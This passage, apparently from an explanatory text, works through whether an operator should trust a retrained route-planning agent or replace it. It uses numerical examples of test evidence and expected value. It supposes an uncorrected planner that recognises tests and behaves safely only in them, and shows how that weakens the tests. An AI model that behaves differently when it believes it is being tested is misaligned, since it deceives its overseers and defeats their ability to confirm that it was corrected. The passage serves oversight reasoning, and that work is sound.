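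| **Attacker** | The software, and the weakness that let the attacker in | Yes, once the weakness is gone |

An objective that an agent learned in training is harder to inspect, so the leader has to rely more on the agent's behaviour, especially in cases where the old and new objectives would lead to different choices.

Suppose engineers have retrained the planner and the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that its goal is now right. In tests, a corrected planner would choose the safer valley road 90% of the time, and an uncorrected one 10%. Two valley choices in a row raise her estimate to about 99%. But if the uncorrected planner can recognise half of the tests as tests and always chooses the valley in those, it will choose the valley in 55% of all tests. Each valley choice then multiplies the odds that the goal is right by only 0.9 / 0.55, or about 1.6, and she needs nine consecutive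 valley choices to become equally confident.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. Replays are a good check that a known problem is gone, but a model could learn to avoid the old incidents and still misbehave in similar ways elsewhere. The leader should therefore also test the planner on roads it has never seen, ideally without the planner being able to tell a test from a real trip.

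Replacement makes more sense when nobody can identify the cause, when the agent may recognise tests or when one more bad decision could kill someone. Suppose the old planner's route is worth 10 to the leader if it serves her goal and -20 if it does not. A less skilled replacement is worth 8 or -20, and she is 95% sure that it serves her goal. The replacement is worth

0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × (-20) = 6.6

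on average. The old planner is worth more only if she is at least 89% sure that its goal is now right. With less at stake, she could reasonably accept more doubt for the sake of its skill.

Installing a new copy of the same software will bring back the same problem unless only the old copy was damaged. For example, reinstalling a route planner removes an attacker's changes, but not a badly chosen weight on speed that was part of the original software. If the leader has no independent replacement, she can plan the routes herself and use the old agent for jobs where its priorities matter less, such as estimating arrival times. She can return other decisions to it gradually, starting with those she can reverse.
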